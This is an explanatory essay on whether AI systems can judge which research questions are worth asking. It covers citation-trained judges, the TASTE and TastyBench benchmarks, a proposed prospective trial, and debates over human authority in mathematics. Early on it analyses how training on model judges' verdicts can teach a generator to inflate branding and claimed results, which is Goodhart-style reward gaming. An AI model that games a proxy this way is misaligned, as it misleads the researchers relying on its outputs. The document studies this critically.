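| B | C, D | 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | D | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | none | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

The advantage is calculated as before, with an average reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.37. The model becomes more likely to write ideas like A and B and less likely to write ideas like C and D. The average is always 0.5, so four worthless ideas get the same total reward as four excellent ones. The reward depends only on how the judge rates the model's ideas against each other.

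After training, the larger of two such models won 81.5% of comparisons with its untrained version, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from later in 2025. When the group used an untrained judge to give the rewards, the model still won 73.0% and 70.5%. Much of the improvement therefore had little to do with citations; learning from them added 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points.

Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared the ideas and decided by majority vote. No person judged the ideas, and nobody carried them out. The models were asked the same question as the judge during its training, which was which of two papers has the higher citation count. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it was right about 84.4% of pairs of real papers. That is a fair defence for real papers with very different citation counts, but two invented ideas that start from the same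 paper are probably much closer, and they have no citation counts to check against. The group acknowledges that the evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real impact and suggests carrying some of them out.

In the published examples, the models describe experiments that never took place and report that they succeeded, because the instructions ask for an abstract like that of a typical paper. In one example, the trained model proposed a way to make language models explore more varied solutions and claimed that the method recovered correct answers other methods miss. Gemini 3 Pro judged this idea "more elegant, better-branded, and arguably more fundamental" than the untrained model's. In another example, it praised an idea for using "trending, scalable methodologies". Training on such verdicts could teach a model to use better branding and promise more impressive results, as well as to improve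 its ideas.

This is Goodhart's law, and a calculation shows why training on a proxy is riskier than sorting with one. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 ideas by adding each idea's value to its fashionable appeal, where the two are independent and vary equally. The highest-scoring idea will on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in value. A perfect judge would find one at 3.2, so the flawed judge is still very useful. Then suppose training makes the generator vary the appeal of its ideas three times as widely, because wording is easier to change than substance. The highest score rises a lot, so the system would seem to have improved to someone watching only the scores, but the value of the winning idea falls to about 1.0.

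So the second model's results show that a model can learn to write ideas that other models predict will be cited. They don't support *improving* on experts, although that is the aim they come closest to. Tong and colleagues say such systems should assist human judgement, not replace it, and warn that people could misuse them to produce poor ideas in large numbers.

Citations could also stop being an independent check. If many researchers relied on the same AI judge, its predictions could come true because researchers followed them. The resulting citations would then appear to confirm those predictions when used to train the next judge.

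## How to test whether an AI judges questions well

Citations and journal tiers are convenient labels because they already exist, but researchers can learn more by asking experts for fresh judgements, or by working on the questions and seeing what results. Fresh judgements can test whether an AI agrees with experts, and results the AI doesn't already know can test whether it can predict them. Apparently nobody has systematically tested whether an AI judges questions better than experts do.

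### Matching experts: TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how often language models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. AI safety is the study of how to understand and reduce risks from AI systems. The work was done in the Anthropic Fellows Program. AI safety is very different from mathematics, but judging proposals in it is similarly difficult because a computer can't check whether they are worth pursuing.

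The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred which questions might have motivated them, then wrote new proposals in response to such questions. The team kept 45 questions with three proposals each. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher). Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their own confidence.

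Since the two pairs never discussed a proposal with each other, Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's. The table shows how often the two pairs agreed about proposals written for the same question.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

At first the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and keeping only the confident judgements raised agreement to just 59%, but doing both raised it to 68%. Averaging the scores of the two people in a pair gave only 57%, so discussion had an effect beyond averaging. However, the 68% is based on fewer than one in five comparisons and has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The procedure may also have worked mainly by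 selecting the easy cases.

A language model sorted the 129 disagreements in the transcripts by cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can fix mistakes like these. In another 23%, the researchers expected different experimental results, which only an experiment could settle. In 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently.

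For the benchmark, the team kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Most of the others scored between 45% and 56%, and the lowest scored 41%. As of 1 December, the newest model in *TASTE*'s results dated from July 2026.

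### What 92 pairs can show

The uncertainty in a score depends on the number of pairs:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of pairs)

The standard error of Fable 5's 60% score on 92 pairs is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 92), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from 50% to 70%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best of them would have reached 60% about half the time. Fable 5's rise from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting is somewhat better evidence that it wasn't guessing. Narrowing the interval to three points either way would take about 1,000 independent pairs.

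The human score is uncertain too. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both, so the team compared one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's for the second. On the 50 of 92 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, the human score is 83%. Without the four proposals that appear in ten pairs each, the human score is about 70% and Fable 5's is 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8. Two of the ten researchers also supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so a high score would mostly reflect agreement with those two people's taste.

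A reader of the online post objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals while the models had not. One of the developers replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which fits the schedule of six minutes for reading and four for discussion but is very little time to decide how somebody should spend four months.

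Baig and colleagues found two biases in the models. First, swapping the two proposals changed the probabilities that models gave by up to 25 percentage points, and the models whose probabilities changed most tended to score worse. Second, the models paid too much attention to the motivating question. The instructions told them to judge the proposals on their merits, but when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it. On the 18 pairs of this kind, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers only 31% of the time. Hiding the question raised the average score of five models on these pairs by 17 points.

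In a further analysis, five models rated which proposal in each pair was more important. These ratings closely tracked the models' own preferences, but their correlation with the researchers' preferences was only 0.07 to 0.23, a more worrying result for anyone who wants an AI to judge importance. The models' novelty ratings correlated more strongly with the researchers' preferences, at 0.36 to 0.51, but the models hardly used novelty when choosing. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a similar finding that AI-written paper reviews mainly emphasize technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do.

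Small changes to the instructions also changed the ranking. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its own. Adding examples of the researchers' past scores raised Kimi K3 to 66% but lowered Opus 5 to 41%. In their explanations, models given examples often relied on which techniques a researcher seemed to like, which can improve a matching score without any better understanding of what makes a proposal good.

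In December 2025, the team also entered two AI-written proposals, chosen from 40, in the fellowship's selection round. The selectors didn't know that a model had written them. One proposal came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Two proposals are too few to prove much, but the design is good because the selectors were making a decision they cared about. In another comparison, AI proposals beat human ones about half the time. The raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result could mean either that the proposals were equally good or that the raters couldn't tell good proposals from bad.

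### Forecasting: TastyBench

*TastyBench*, which Parv Mahajan and two co-authors published in 2025, tests models on how quickly papers gather citations. The authors took 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reward, and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. They fitted a straight line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months:

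citations after t months = a + b × t

The slope b is the citation velocity. A language model reduced each abstract to a description of the approach, without results. Other models chose one description from each pair. The authors turned these choices into a ranking and compared it with the ranking by citation velocity.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly. Asking them which project to pursue, rather than which paper had gathered citations faster, made little difference. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, didn't help much either. When Gemini was given the full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true one. The authors concluded that these models lack superhuman research taste, but not that they are worse than people, because no people took the test.

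This seems to contradict the result from Tong and colleagues, whose AI judges picked the more cited paper more than 80% of the time. But those judges were trained on citations, saw abstracts that included results, and compared only papers with very different citation counts. Large differences in citations make the choice much easier. Suppose a judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with citations, and both follow a bell curve. The judge will pick the more cited paper in about 67% of randomly chosen pairs, but in about 85% of pairs whose citations are 2.5 standard deviations apart.

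A narrow topic also makes the test harder, because a judge can't use the topic's popularity to rank the 38 papers. So the two results could both be right, and the TastyBench result is probably more relevant to a researcher choosing between similar projects. It is also noisier. With 38 papers, a judge guessing at random could easily get a correlation anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3, so the test could miss modest skill.

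### Ideas that looked good until someone tried them

Carrying out an idea tests a forecast more directly than counting citations, which measure how other people received a paper. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from topics they had chosen. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. All were about new ways of prompting language models. The participants spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as the dataset but not the central method. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

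| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work was done, but lower afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, although with 43 projects their lower final scores could be due to chance. Scores before the work were mostly poor predictors of scores afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterwards.

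The reviewers' comments help explain this. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked how exciting that would be. Afterwards they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative, or that it used too much computing. Some AI ideas had also appealed to reviewers partly because they included expensive plans, such as having native speakers rate the outputs. The researchers replaced these studies with automatic scoring in six AI ideas and no human ideas. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusion.

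This is a serious problem for any judge that learns from ratings of ideas, including TASTE's labels, because the raters may be approving a good description rather than a good idea. But the study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date, so it doesn't show that AI ideas are still worse. Also, a three-month project can test whether an idea works, but not whether it opens up a new subject. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict how experiments turn out, which would at least let them learn from results instead of first impressions.

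### A trial of AI against experts and chance

To test whether a judge improves on experts, somebody has to work on questions that it picks and they would pass over. A prospective trial, which fixes the choices before any outcome exists, could go as follows:

1. Organisers collect a large pool of open questions and rewrite them in a uniform style.
2. The AI judge and a panel of experts each choose the same number of questions, without seeing each other's choices. A lottery draws a third list from the same pool.
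3. The organisers seal the three lists and mix the questions together.
4. Researchers or AI systems spend the same effort on every question, without knowing who chose it, and report failures as well as successes.
5. The organisers publish all the results at once, in the same format.
6. Years later, assessors who still don't know who chose each question judge what came of it.

Without the lottery, a tie between the AI and the experts could mean either that both had chosen well or that neither had done better than chance. Questions on both lists can't show which side chose better, so the best evidence would come from questions that the AI ranked highly and the experts ranked low.

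The assessors would need a scale. They could use Epoch AI's four tiers for open problems. Mathematicians assigned each problem to a tier before anyone had solved it.

| Tier | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, tried by two independent teams, and connected to broader questions, but no large research programme's priority | A lower bound for a relative of the number R(k) |
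| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy to work at this level regularly | A family of surfaces with as many singular points as one likes, in a setting where 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 |
| Major advance | Typical researchers across a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and learn the outline | A polynomial whose roots have a particular rare set of symmetries |
| Breakthrough | Typical mathematicians in any area would want to know | A method for deciding whether a knot comes undone if one strand passes through another once |

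Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* calls the benchmark "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". Preregistration makes it harder for people to decide afterwards that whatever AI solved was trivial, or profound. Assessors in the trial could use the same tiers to rate each question at the start and, later, what it had led to. They should record fruitfulness separately, because the tiers describe how people would receive a solution, not what it would lead to.

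Epoch AI also suggests that solving such problems may be a sign of research taste, but warns that this isn't guaranteed. It is at most a sign of taste in choosing approaches, because mathematicians had already chosen the problems. *TastyBench* makes the same distinction, between picking a mountain and picking a route up it.

### What the trial would cost

Suppose the AI's questions really do turn out better than the experts' 60% of the time. Detecting this reliably takes about 200 comparisons, so each of the three lists needs about 200 results that assessors can judge. Nearly every project in experimental fields produces such a result, so about 600 questions in all would be enough there.

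At the 9% success rate of OpenAI's October release in mathematics, getting 200 answers per list would take about 2,200 questions per list, or 6,700 altogether. The pool would have to be several times larger than that to give the judges a real choice. OpenConjecture found 890 conjectures in about six weeks of papers, so three years of papers should supply more than 20,000.

| Who does the work | Cost per question | Questions | Total |
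| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, about 100 hours each | $2,900 | 600 | $1.7 million |
| AI agents on an open-ended project | $18,000 | 600 | $11 million |
| A mathematician for a year | $100,000 | 600 | $60 million |
| An AI prover, four attempts | $200 | 6,700 | $1.3 million |

The first row uses the rates in Si and colleagues' study, which paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and $50 for each review. The second row is the computing cost of a project in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which agents worked for a total of 800 hours on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The salary in the third row is an assumption.

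The last row follows Epoch AI's testing procedure, which allows four attempts per problem and up to a million tokens of output in each. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) *Behold Mythos!* gives Fable 5's price as $50 per million output tokens, so four attempts at the full length would cost $200 per problem. Input tokens would cost extra, and a public model with this budget might succeed less than 9% of the time.

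Reading the answers would cost nearly as much as finding them. If three mathematicians, each paid $500 a day, spent a day on each of 600 answers, it would cost $900,000. The expert panel would also need more than 300 hours to spend just one minute on each of 20,000 questions. Even so, the whole mathematical trial would cost a few million dollars, much less than paying people to attempt the questions.

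### How mathematics could shorten the wait

With human researchers, the trial would take several years to produce answers and many more to show their effects. AI systems can attempt thousands of mathematical questions within weeks, and Lean can check the proofs, so there is no need to wait for referees. It would still take a long time to find out what further research each answer leads to.

A second experiment could speed this up. Organisers would give a randomly chosen half of a group of AI agents the answer to a question. All the agents would then work on other open problems in the same subject with the same budget. If the agents with the answer solve more, the answer was useful, and random assignment rules out the possibility that they had easier problems. A computer would have to be able to check whether each problem had been solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes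 such a set of problems, a Lean version of Bloom's list of 68 Erdős problems. A trial would need many more, since few new answers will bear on any particular 68.

This would measure fruitfulness within weeks, but only for machines and only for problems that somebody has already stated. An answer that gave people a better definition, or led them to ask something new, could score zero. Human assessors would still need to look at the results after five and ten years. If the quick measure predicted their verdicts, later trials could rely on it more.

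### Remembered outcomes and hindsight

A language model's training data may include how old questions turned out. TastyBench tested models that were newer than the papers it used, so their training data may have included some of the citation counts. Memorized counts would have raised the models' scores, so they can't explain why the scores were low, but they would make a high score hard to interpret.

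In the discussion of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, one commenter proposes measuring how much a model remembers of a paper by giving it the title and authors and asking it to recall everything it can. The answers of an older model, which can't have read the paper, show how much could be guessed. A simpler precaution is to use papers that appeared after the model's release, as Tong and colleagues and Gangloff did. TASTE used newly written proposals, and its developers share them only on request, which should help keep them out of training data. In a prospective trial, the model can't remember the outcome because it judges the questions before the research is done.

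Hindsight can also affect the choice of test cases. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude and asked models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, judged whether the AI's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

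But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. Suppose researchers go wrong at one decision in ten and a model goes wrong at two in ten, independently. The researchers are better, yet when they go wrong, the model will do well 80% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that its comparison isn't like-for-like. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of progress between models, because they all faced the same moments. To compare models with people, Anthropic would have to choose moments at random, before anyone knew how the sessions ended.

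### Self-fulfilling choices and checkable questions

If people learn that a famous AI system or mathematician chose a question, they may be more likely to build on its answer. The lists should therefore stay sealed until the last assessment. Keeping them sealed for ten years will be hard, especially if the judge's developer wants to advertise its successes. The assessors also shouldn't use the AI judge themselves during that time, because they may adopt its preferences and rate its choices more favorably as a result.

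The fastest version of the trial would also favour questions whose answers a computer can check. Suppose an AI prover can answer 20% of checkable questions and 2% of the rest, and that all the questions are equally valuable. If 90% of the AI judge's picks are checkable, the prover will answer about 18% of them. If half of the experts' picks are checkable, it will answer 11%. The AI judge would seem much better than the experts only because it chose more questions that suited the prover.

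Epoch AI acknowledges that its benchmark has this bias. The problems mostly ask for a particular object or algorithm, because a program has to be able to verify the solutions. Combinatorics and number theory are over-represented, and building new theories is largely missing. Ideally, Epoch AI would have taken a random sample of all unsolved problems. It also says that AI may be unusually good at problems with checkable solutions, in which case success on the benchmark wouldn't carry over to the rest of mathematics. Epoch AI roughly guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution. Its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first of the problems AI solved was in the lowest tier.

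To reduce the bias, a trial can sort the pool of questions in advance by subject, tier and how easily a computer could check an answer, then have the AI, the experts and the lottery each choose the same number from every group. It should also report the share of questions answered separately from the value of the answers, so that a judge can't win just by choosing questions that are easy to answer. Lean already makes many more questions checkable by computer, because it can check a proof of any statement that mathematicians can express in it. But it can't check whether a new definition is good or whether a theory explains anything. People would have to do most of the assessing for questions like these, and the trial would probably take about as long as it would without AI.

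## Who should decide what is worth asking

If the assessors in such a trial found ten years later that the AI's questions had led to more than the experts' had, that would be a good reason to listen to the AI. It wouldn't show that the AI should set research priorities, because predicting what people will value is different from having the authority to decide it.

The same difference comes up in medicine, where some ethicists have proposed a program that predicts which treatment an unconscious patient would want from the choices of similar people. Even if the program were perfect, doctors would still have to ask a patient who is awake, because treatment requires the patient's actual consent. The patient might also decide differently after talking it over.

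The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people should normally accept an authority if following it helps them do what they have reason to do better than relying on their own judgement would. For example, hikers should normally follow a good mountain guide. On this view, an AI that reliably picked better research questions would have some claim to be followed. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. The AI's claim therefore depends largely on whether choosing research questions is one of those matters.

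Even perfect predictions can leave something to decide. Suppose three equally large groups of mathematicians rank three questions.

| What the group values most | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses | A | B | C |
| Explanation | B | C | A |
| Beauty | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no question is the majority's favorite. If the mathematicians vote on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins, but if they start with B against C, A wins. Somebody has to choose the procedure, and even a program that predicted all of these rankings without error wouldn't have enough information to choose it.

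### Braverman's argument

Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that the decision belongs to people however good AI becomes. Braverman is a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton, and his argument has roughly five steps:

1. Truth doesn't make a theorem significant, because all true theorems are equally true.
2. Practical use usually doesn't either, because most theorems have no direct application.
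3. So a theorem's significance comes from the value that people assign to it.
4. People are therefore the reference point for what is worth doing in mathematics, not competitors whom AI might overtake.
5. So "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", even if it gets better than people at proposing good questions.

The third step doesn't quite follow from the first two, because truth and use aren't the only alternatives. A conjecture that connects two subjects differs from the invented one about the digits of π, regardless of how people feel about them. Braverman could reply that connections matter only because people want to understand mathematics. That seems right, but the judgement then has two parts. People decide that they want understanding, but which questions will bring more of it is a matter of fact, and an AI could be better than people at finding that out.

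The fifth step is hard to deny, mainly because of its last two words. What matters to a group of people is a fact about them, so an outsider can't decide it for them, but can discover it, predict it, or change it by persuasion. The argument supports letting people make the final decision, but it doesn't show that they know best or that AI won't influence what they say.

Braverman defends the community's right to change its mind with an analogy. If someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed that day, nobody would accuse the appraisers of moving the goalposts. The analogy fits proofs better than questions, because mathematicians rewarded proofs partly for being hard to find, whereas a question can remain just as important when answers become easy to find.

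It is also unclear who "us" refers to. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, doubts that mathematicians agree on why they value what they do, or even on whether their goal is to foster understanding or to discover new truths. Bloom writes that tastes differ widely even within the board that chose Epoch AI's open problems. Braverman wants each camp to make its case and the community to decide how to combine their views. As the voting example shows, the result may depend on the method the community uses.

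### Neglected questions, useful questions and good advice

Research communities sometimes ignore good questions. In 1844 Hermann Grassmann, a German schoolteacher, published a general theory of spaces with any number of dimensions. Hardly anyone read it, and the publisher later scrapped the unsold copies, but much of it is now basic linear algebra. It is hard to believe that Grassmann's work was insignificant in 1844 and that the mathematicians who ignored it made no mistake, yet both would follow if significance were simply the value people assign.

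The best reply is that the mathematicians who overlooked Grassmann's work were mistaken by their own standards, because they already prized general methods and failed to recognise one. On this view, a question's worth depends on what people would value if they understood it properly, not on what they value today. This answers the objection to Braverman's third step, but it gives AI a larger role, since an AI might know better than mathematicians what they would value after years of study. It also makes it easier for anyone to claim to speak for people's better-informed selves. The only real check on such a claim is whether people come to agree with it once they have learned more, as they did with Grassmann.

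People's behaviour may also conflict with the values they profess. Sussman (2026), in *Only Anatevka*, notes that mathematicians call understanding their true goal and criticise AI companies for neglecting it, but doubts that mathematicians' own reward system is set up to produce much of it. An AI judge trained on publications and prizes would learn what the community rewards rather than the values it professes. Sussman thinks mathematicians are responsible for fixing this mismatch, which fits Braverman's view that they must take charge of their own values.

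Another objection is that some questions matter because they are useful, whether or not mathematicians care about them. The question of how hard it is to factor large numbers matters to people who bank online, even if every number theorist finds it dull. Antieau (2026), in *Fast math/slow math*, warns that mathematicians can't expect to keep their place in society unless they use every available tool to help with its great challenges. Braverman's second step covers only most theorems, so it allows for exceptions. Usefulness is also a value that people assign, but many of those people aren't mathematicians. If the objection is right, a question's value still depends on people, but not only on mathematicians.

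AI could also work as an adviser that shows people what follows from values they already hold. For example, it might show a mathematician who prizes connections between fields that a question they dismissed contains a hidden connection of that kind. This imposes nothing on the mathematician, and Braverman welcomes such help with exploring and evaluating. Even an adviser that could work out everything people's values imply would leave them with decisions to make, because those values often don't settle the matter. Someone who has never considered how much a question's consequences should count against its resistance to known methods has no answer yet for an adviser to uncover. An adviser also chooses which implications to mention, so it can steer people while saying only true things.

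Borretti (2026) argues in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* that once AI exceeds people in taste and intuition, someone who points it at problems will get worse results than someone who supplies a proof checker, pays for the computing and leaves it alone. Judging which results are worse requires a standard. If people set that standard, they have decided what counts as a good result and handed over only the search. Otherwise, Borretti needs to say where the standard comes from.

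Borretti also predicts that firms which insist on human understanding will lose to firms that don't. That may well happen, but predicting who will decide doesn't settle who should. Braverman's answer to such predictions is that "a forecast is not a plan". Similar predictions were made long ago. Harris (2021), in *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, quotes Reuben Hersh's recollection that Paul Cohen, a Fields Medallist, had enraged him decades earlier by predicting that computers would replace mathematicians.

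### Agency and unfinished progress

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, take a less absolute position. They want mathematicians to care less about who proved what first and more about intellectual agency, by which they mean deep understanding, judgement, vision, communication and looking after a shared mathematical culture. They argue that society will need mathematicians to "formulate and prioritize questions" even if AI does most of the research, but concede that AI may eventually become better at this too.

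That would not change Braverman's position. Etingof and Gerovitch would lose one reason for employing mathematicians, their skill, but would still have others, such as that mathematics exists to expand human knowledge and that its role in culture is irreducibly human. They also list four functions of mathematics: discovering fundamental truths, forming part of human culture, supplying tools for applications and training people to think. A question can serve one of these functions but not the others, so setting priorities involves trade-offs that skill alone can't settle.

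In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguishes two models of progress. In the checklist model, mathematics advances mainly by solving a list of major problems. In the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended. Under the checklist model, people decide what is worth asking when they write the list, and AI can do the rest. Under the generative encounter model, each answer can change what is worth asking next, so people have to stay involved. The unit distance result fits the second model better, because it led mathematicians back to the sum-product conjecture, which nobody had asked the AI about.

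Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician at the DeepMind Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, adds that the development of mathematics is "for the time being" negotiated with human purpose, desire and experience. That qualification leaves open the possibility, which Braverman rules out, that mathematics could one day be guided by purposes other than human ones.

### Could AI be a source of mathematical value?

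One could defend this possibility by denying that people create mathematical value. The philosopher Penelope Maddy argues in *Defending the Axioms* (2011) that mathematical depth is objective, and that a mathematician's fondness for a theorem doesn't make it deep. If so, an AI could detect depth that people miss. But this would make AI a better judge of value rather than a source of it. People could also agree that a question is deep and still reasonably prefer to spend their lives on another.

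A bolder defence starts from Braverman's third step. If significance comes from those who assign value, and an AI came to care about mathematics as people do, then some theorems would matter to the AI. The first two steps don't show that only people can assign value. Someone could hold this view without thinking that the AI should overrule anybody. They could say that mathematics had gained a second community, and that a question that bores every human might be worth asking for the AI's sake.

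The obvious reply is that an AI can rank questions without caring about them. The AI judges described so far give high scores to whatever people designed or trained them to favor, which is no evidence that anything matters to them. There is no agreed test for whether anything matters to an AI. If an AI passed such a test, Braverman's conclusion would still hold, because what matters to an AI would still not be what matters to us. But his claim that humans are the "ultimate reference point" would be much harder to defend.

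Even mathematicians who expect a great deal from AI tend not to go this far. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) takes seriously the possibility of robustly superhuman systems and thinks the profession needs a radical rethink, but he hopes for a future in which institutions deepen human understanding.

### Polanyi's republic and Kitcher's public

If people should decide, we still have to settle which people. Michael Polanyi, whose views on tacit knowledge came up earlier, argued in his 1962 essay *The Republic of Science* that researchers should choose their own problems, each taking account of what the others have found. He compared them to people doing a jigsaw puzzle together. They do best if they can all see the puzzle, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. If each works alone on a separate copy, they gain little from one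 another. Likewise, Polanyi argued, isolated scientists would soon use up the problems suggested by what they already knew, and science would come to a standstill.

Nobody is in charge of Polanyi's republic of science, but scientists judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements coordinate science as a whole. Polanyi compared this to a market, with published results serving as prices. He thought the public should pay for science without steering it, because nobody can foresee its benefits. *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), an essay by András Juhász, gives this view some support, noting that mathematicians developed large parts of the subject for its beauty and later found practical uses for many of the results. But a self-governing community can follow fashion, and people outside it have no say in whether it studies problems that affect them.

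Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) gives them one. Like Braverman, Kitcher holds that significance depends on human interests, but he means everybody's interests. In what he calls well-ordered science, representatives of the different outlooks in a society first learn from researchers what each line of inquiry might yield. They then learn about one another's needs and revise their own preferences. Experts estimate the chances of success, and the representatives agree on priorities or, if they can't, vote. Kitcher didn't want an uninformed majority to choose. Nor did he expect societies to hold this discussion in full. Science is well ordered if its agenda matches what such a discussion would have produced.

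This last feature creates a difficulty that Kitcher had little reason to consider in 2001. If the agenda only has to match the result of an imaginary discussion, an AI that predicted the result could make science well ordered without any real discussion, and its prediction would replace people's authority to set the agenda. The best response is probably to require some real discussion. Without it, nobody could check the AI's prediction, and people would never learn what is supposed to make their preferences worth following.

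### A company's list of 4,000 problems

OpenAI chose the roughly 4,000 problems that its unreleased model attempted. Polanyi's republic of science seems at first to allow this, since anyone may choose a problem. Juhász argues that mathematicians shouldn't preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working, and that the aim is to enlarge public knowledge, whoever makes the discoveries.

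But Polanyi's system works only if researchers can see one another's results. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted on 21 September 2026, announced that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The papers followed 15 days later. During those two weeks, mathematicians knew that the answers existed but couldn't build on them, and some may have been working on problems that the model had already solved.

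OpenAI also tried far more problems than one participant in Polanyi's republic could. Braverman puts the academic research community in the United States at roughly 8,000 people, so OpenAI tried about one problem for every two of them. A market coordinates people well when no single buyer can move the price, and a company that can try thousands of problems at once is more like a monopolist. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which protests against a Caltech event where participants use AI models to attack open problems, says that mathematicians normally take care not to beat colleagues to a result at the last moment. Its signatories worry that people will be forced to abandon projects when AI gets there first. Sussman asks "Forced by whom?", since mathematicians themselves give most of the credit to whoever finishes first. His point about credit is fair, but even if the rewards changed,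 mathematicians still wouldn't know which problems a company is about to try.

Mathematicians have asked for more say. OpenAI approached several of them about setting up an advisory board, and they formed an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood. After receiving more than 600 replies to a survey, the group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), in which it asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, to document how they chose each set of problems, and to leave the development of human understanding to the community. OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice in publishing the October results, but it continues the tests because it considers them important for developing tools for scientists. It didn't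 explain in its announcement how it chose the problems.

The Association for Human Mathematics accuses OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central premise (AHM, 2026). It is reasonable to call this discourteous, but the group never had the power to forbid anything. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) acknowledges that companies can ignore the group and that its nine members aren't a representative sample of mathematicians.

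By Kitcher's standard they are even less representative, because the group does not include the people who might use the results or who pay for mathematics through their taxes. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) has the same limitation. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met for two days and concluded that mathematicians are best placed to shape the direction of research. They may be right, but a group of mathematicians was likely to reach that conclusion.

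Kitcher's view wouldn't necessarily stop a company from spending its own money on problems it likes. His test would be whether informed people would have chosen the whole agenda, including the months that mathematicians spend reading the company's papers. *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026) quotes the advisory group's warning that mathematical research "cannot consist only of understanding results produced by AI labs".

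The public could have more influence if it had its own computing power. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, came out four months before OpenAI's release. According to The Next Web, it calls for much more public oversight of the AI industry and for public investment in computing as an alternative to companies' private systems. With such computers, a publicly accountable body could draw up its own list of problems, though it would still have to decide how to weigh mathematicians' curiosity against everyone else's needs.

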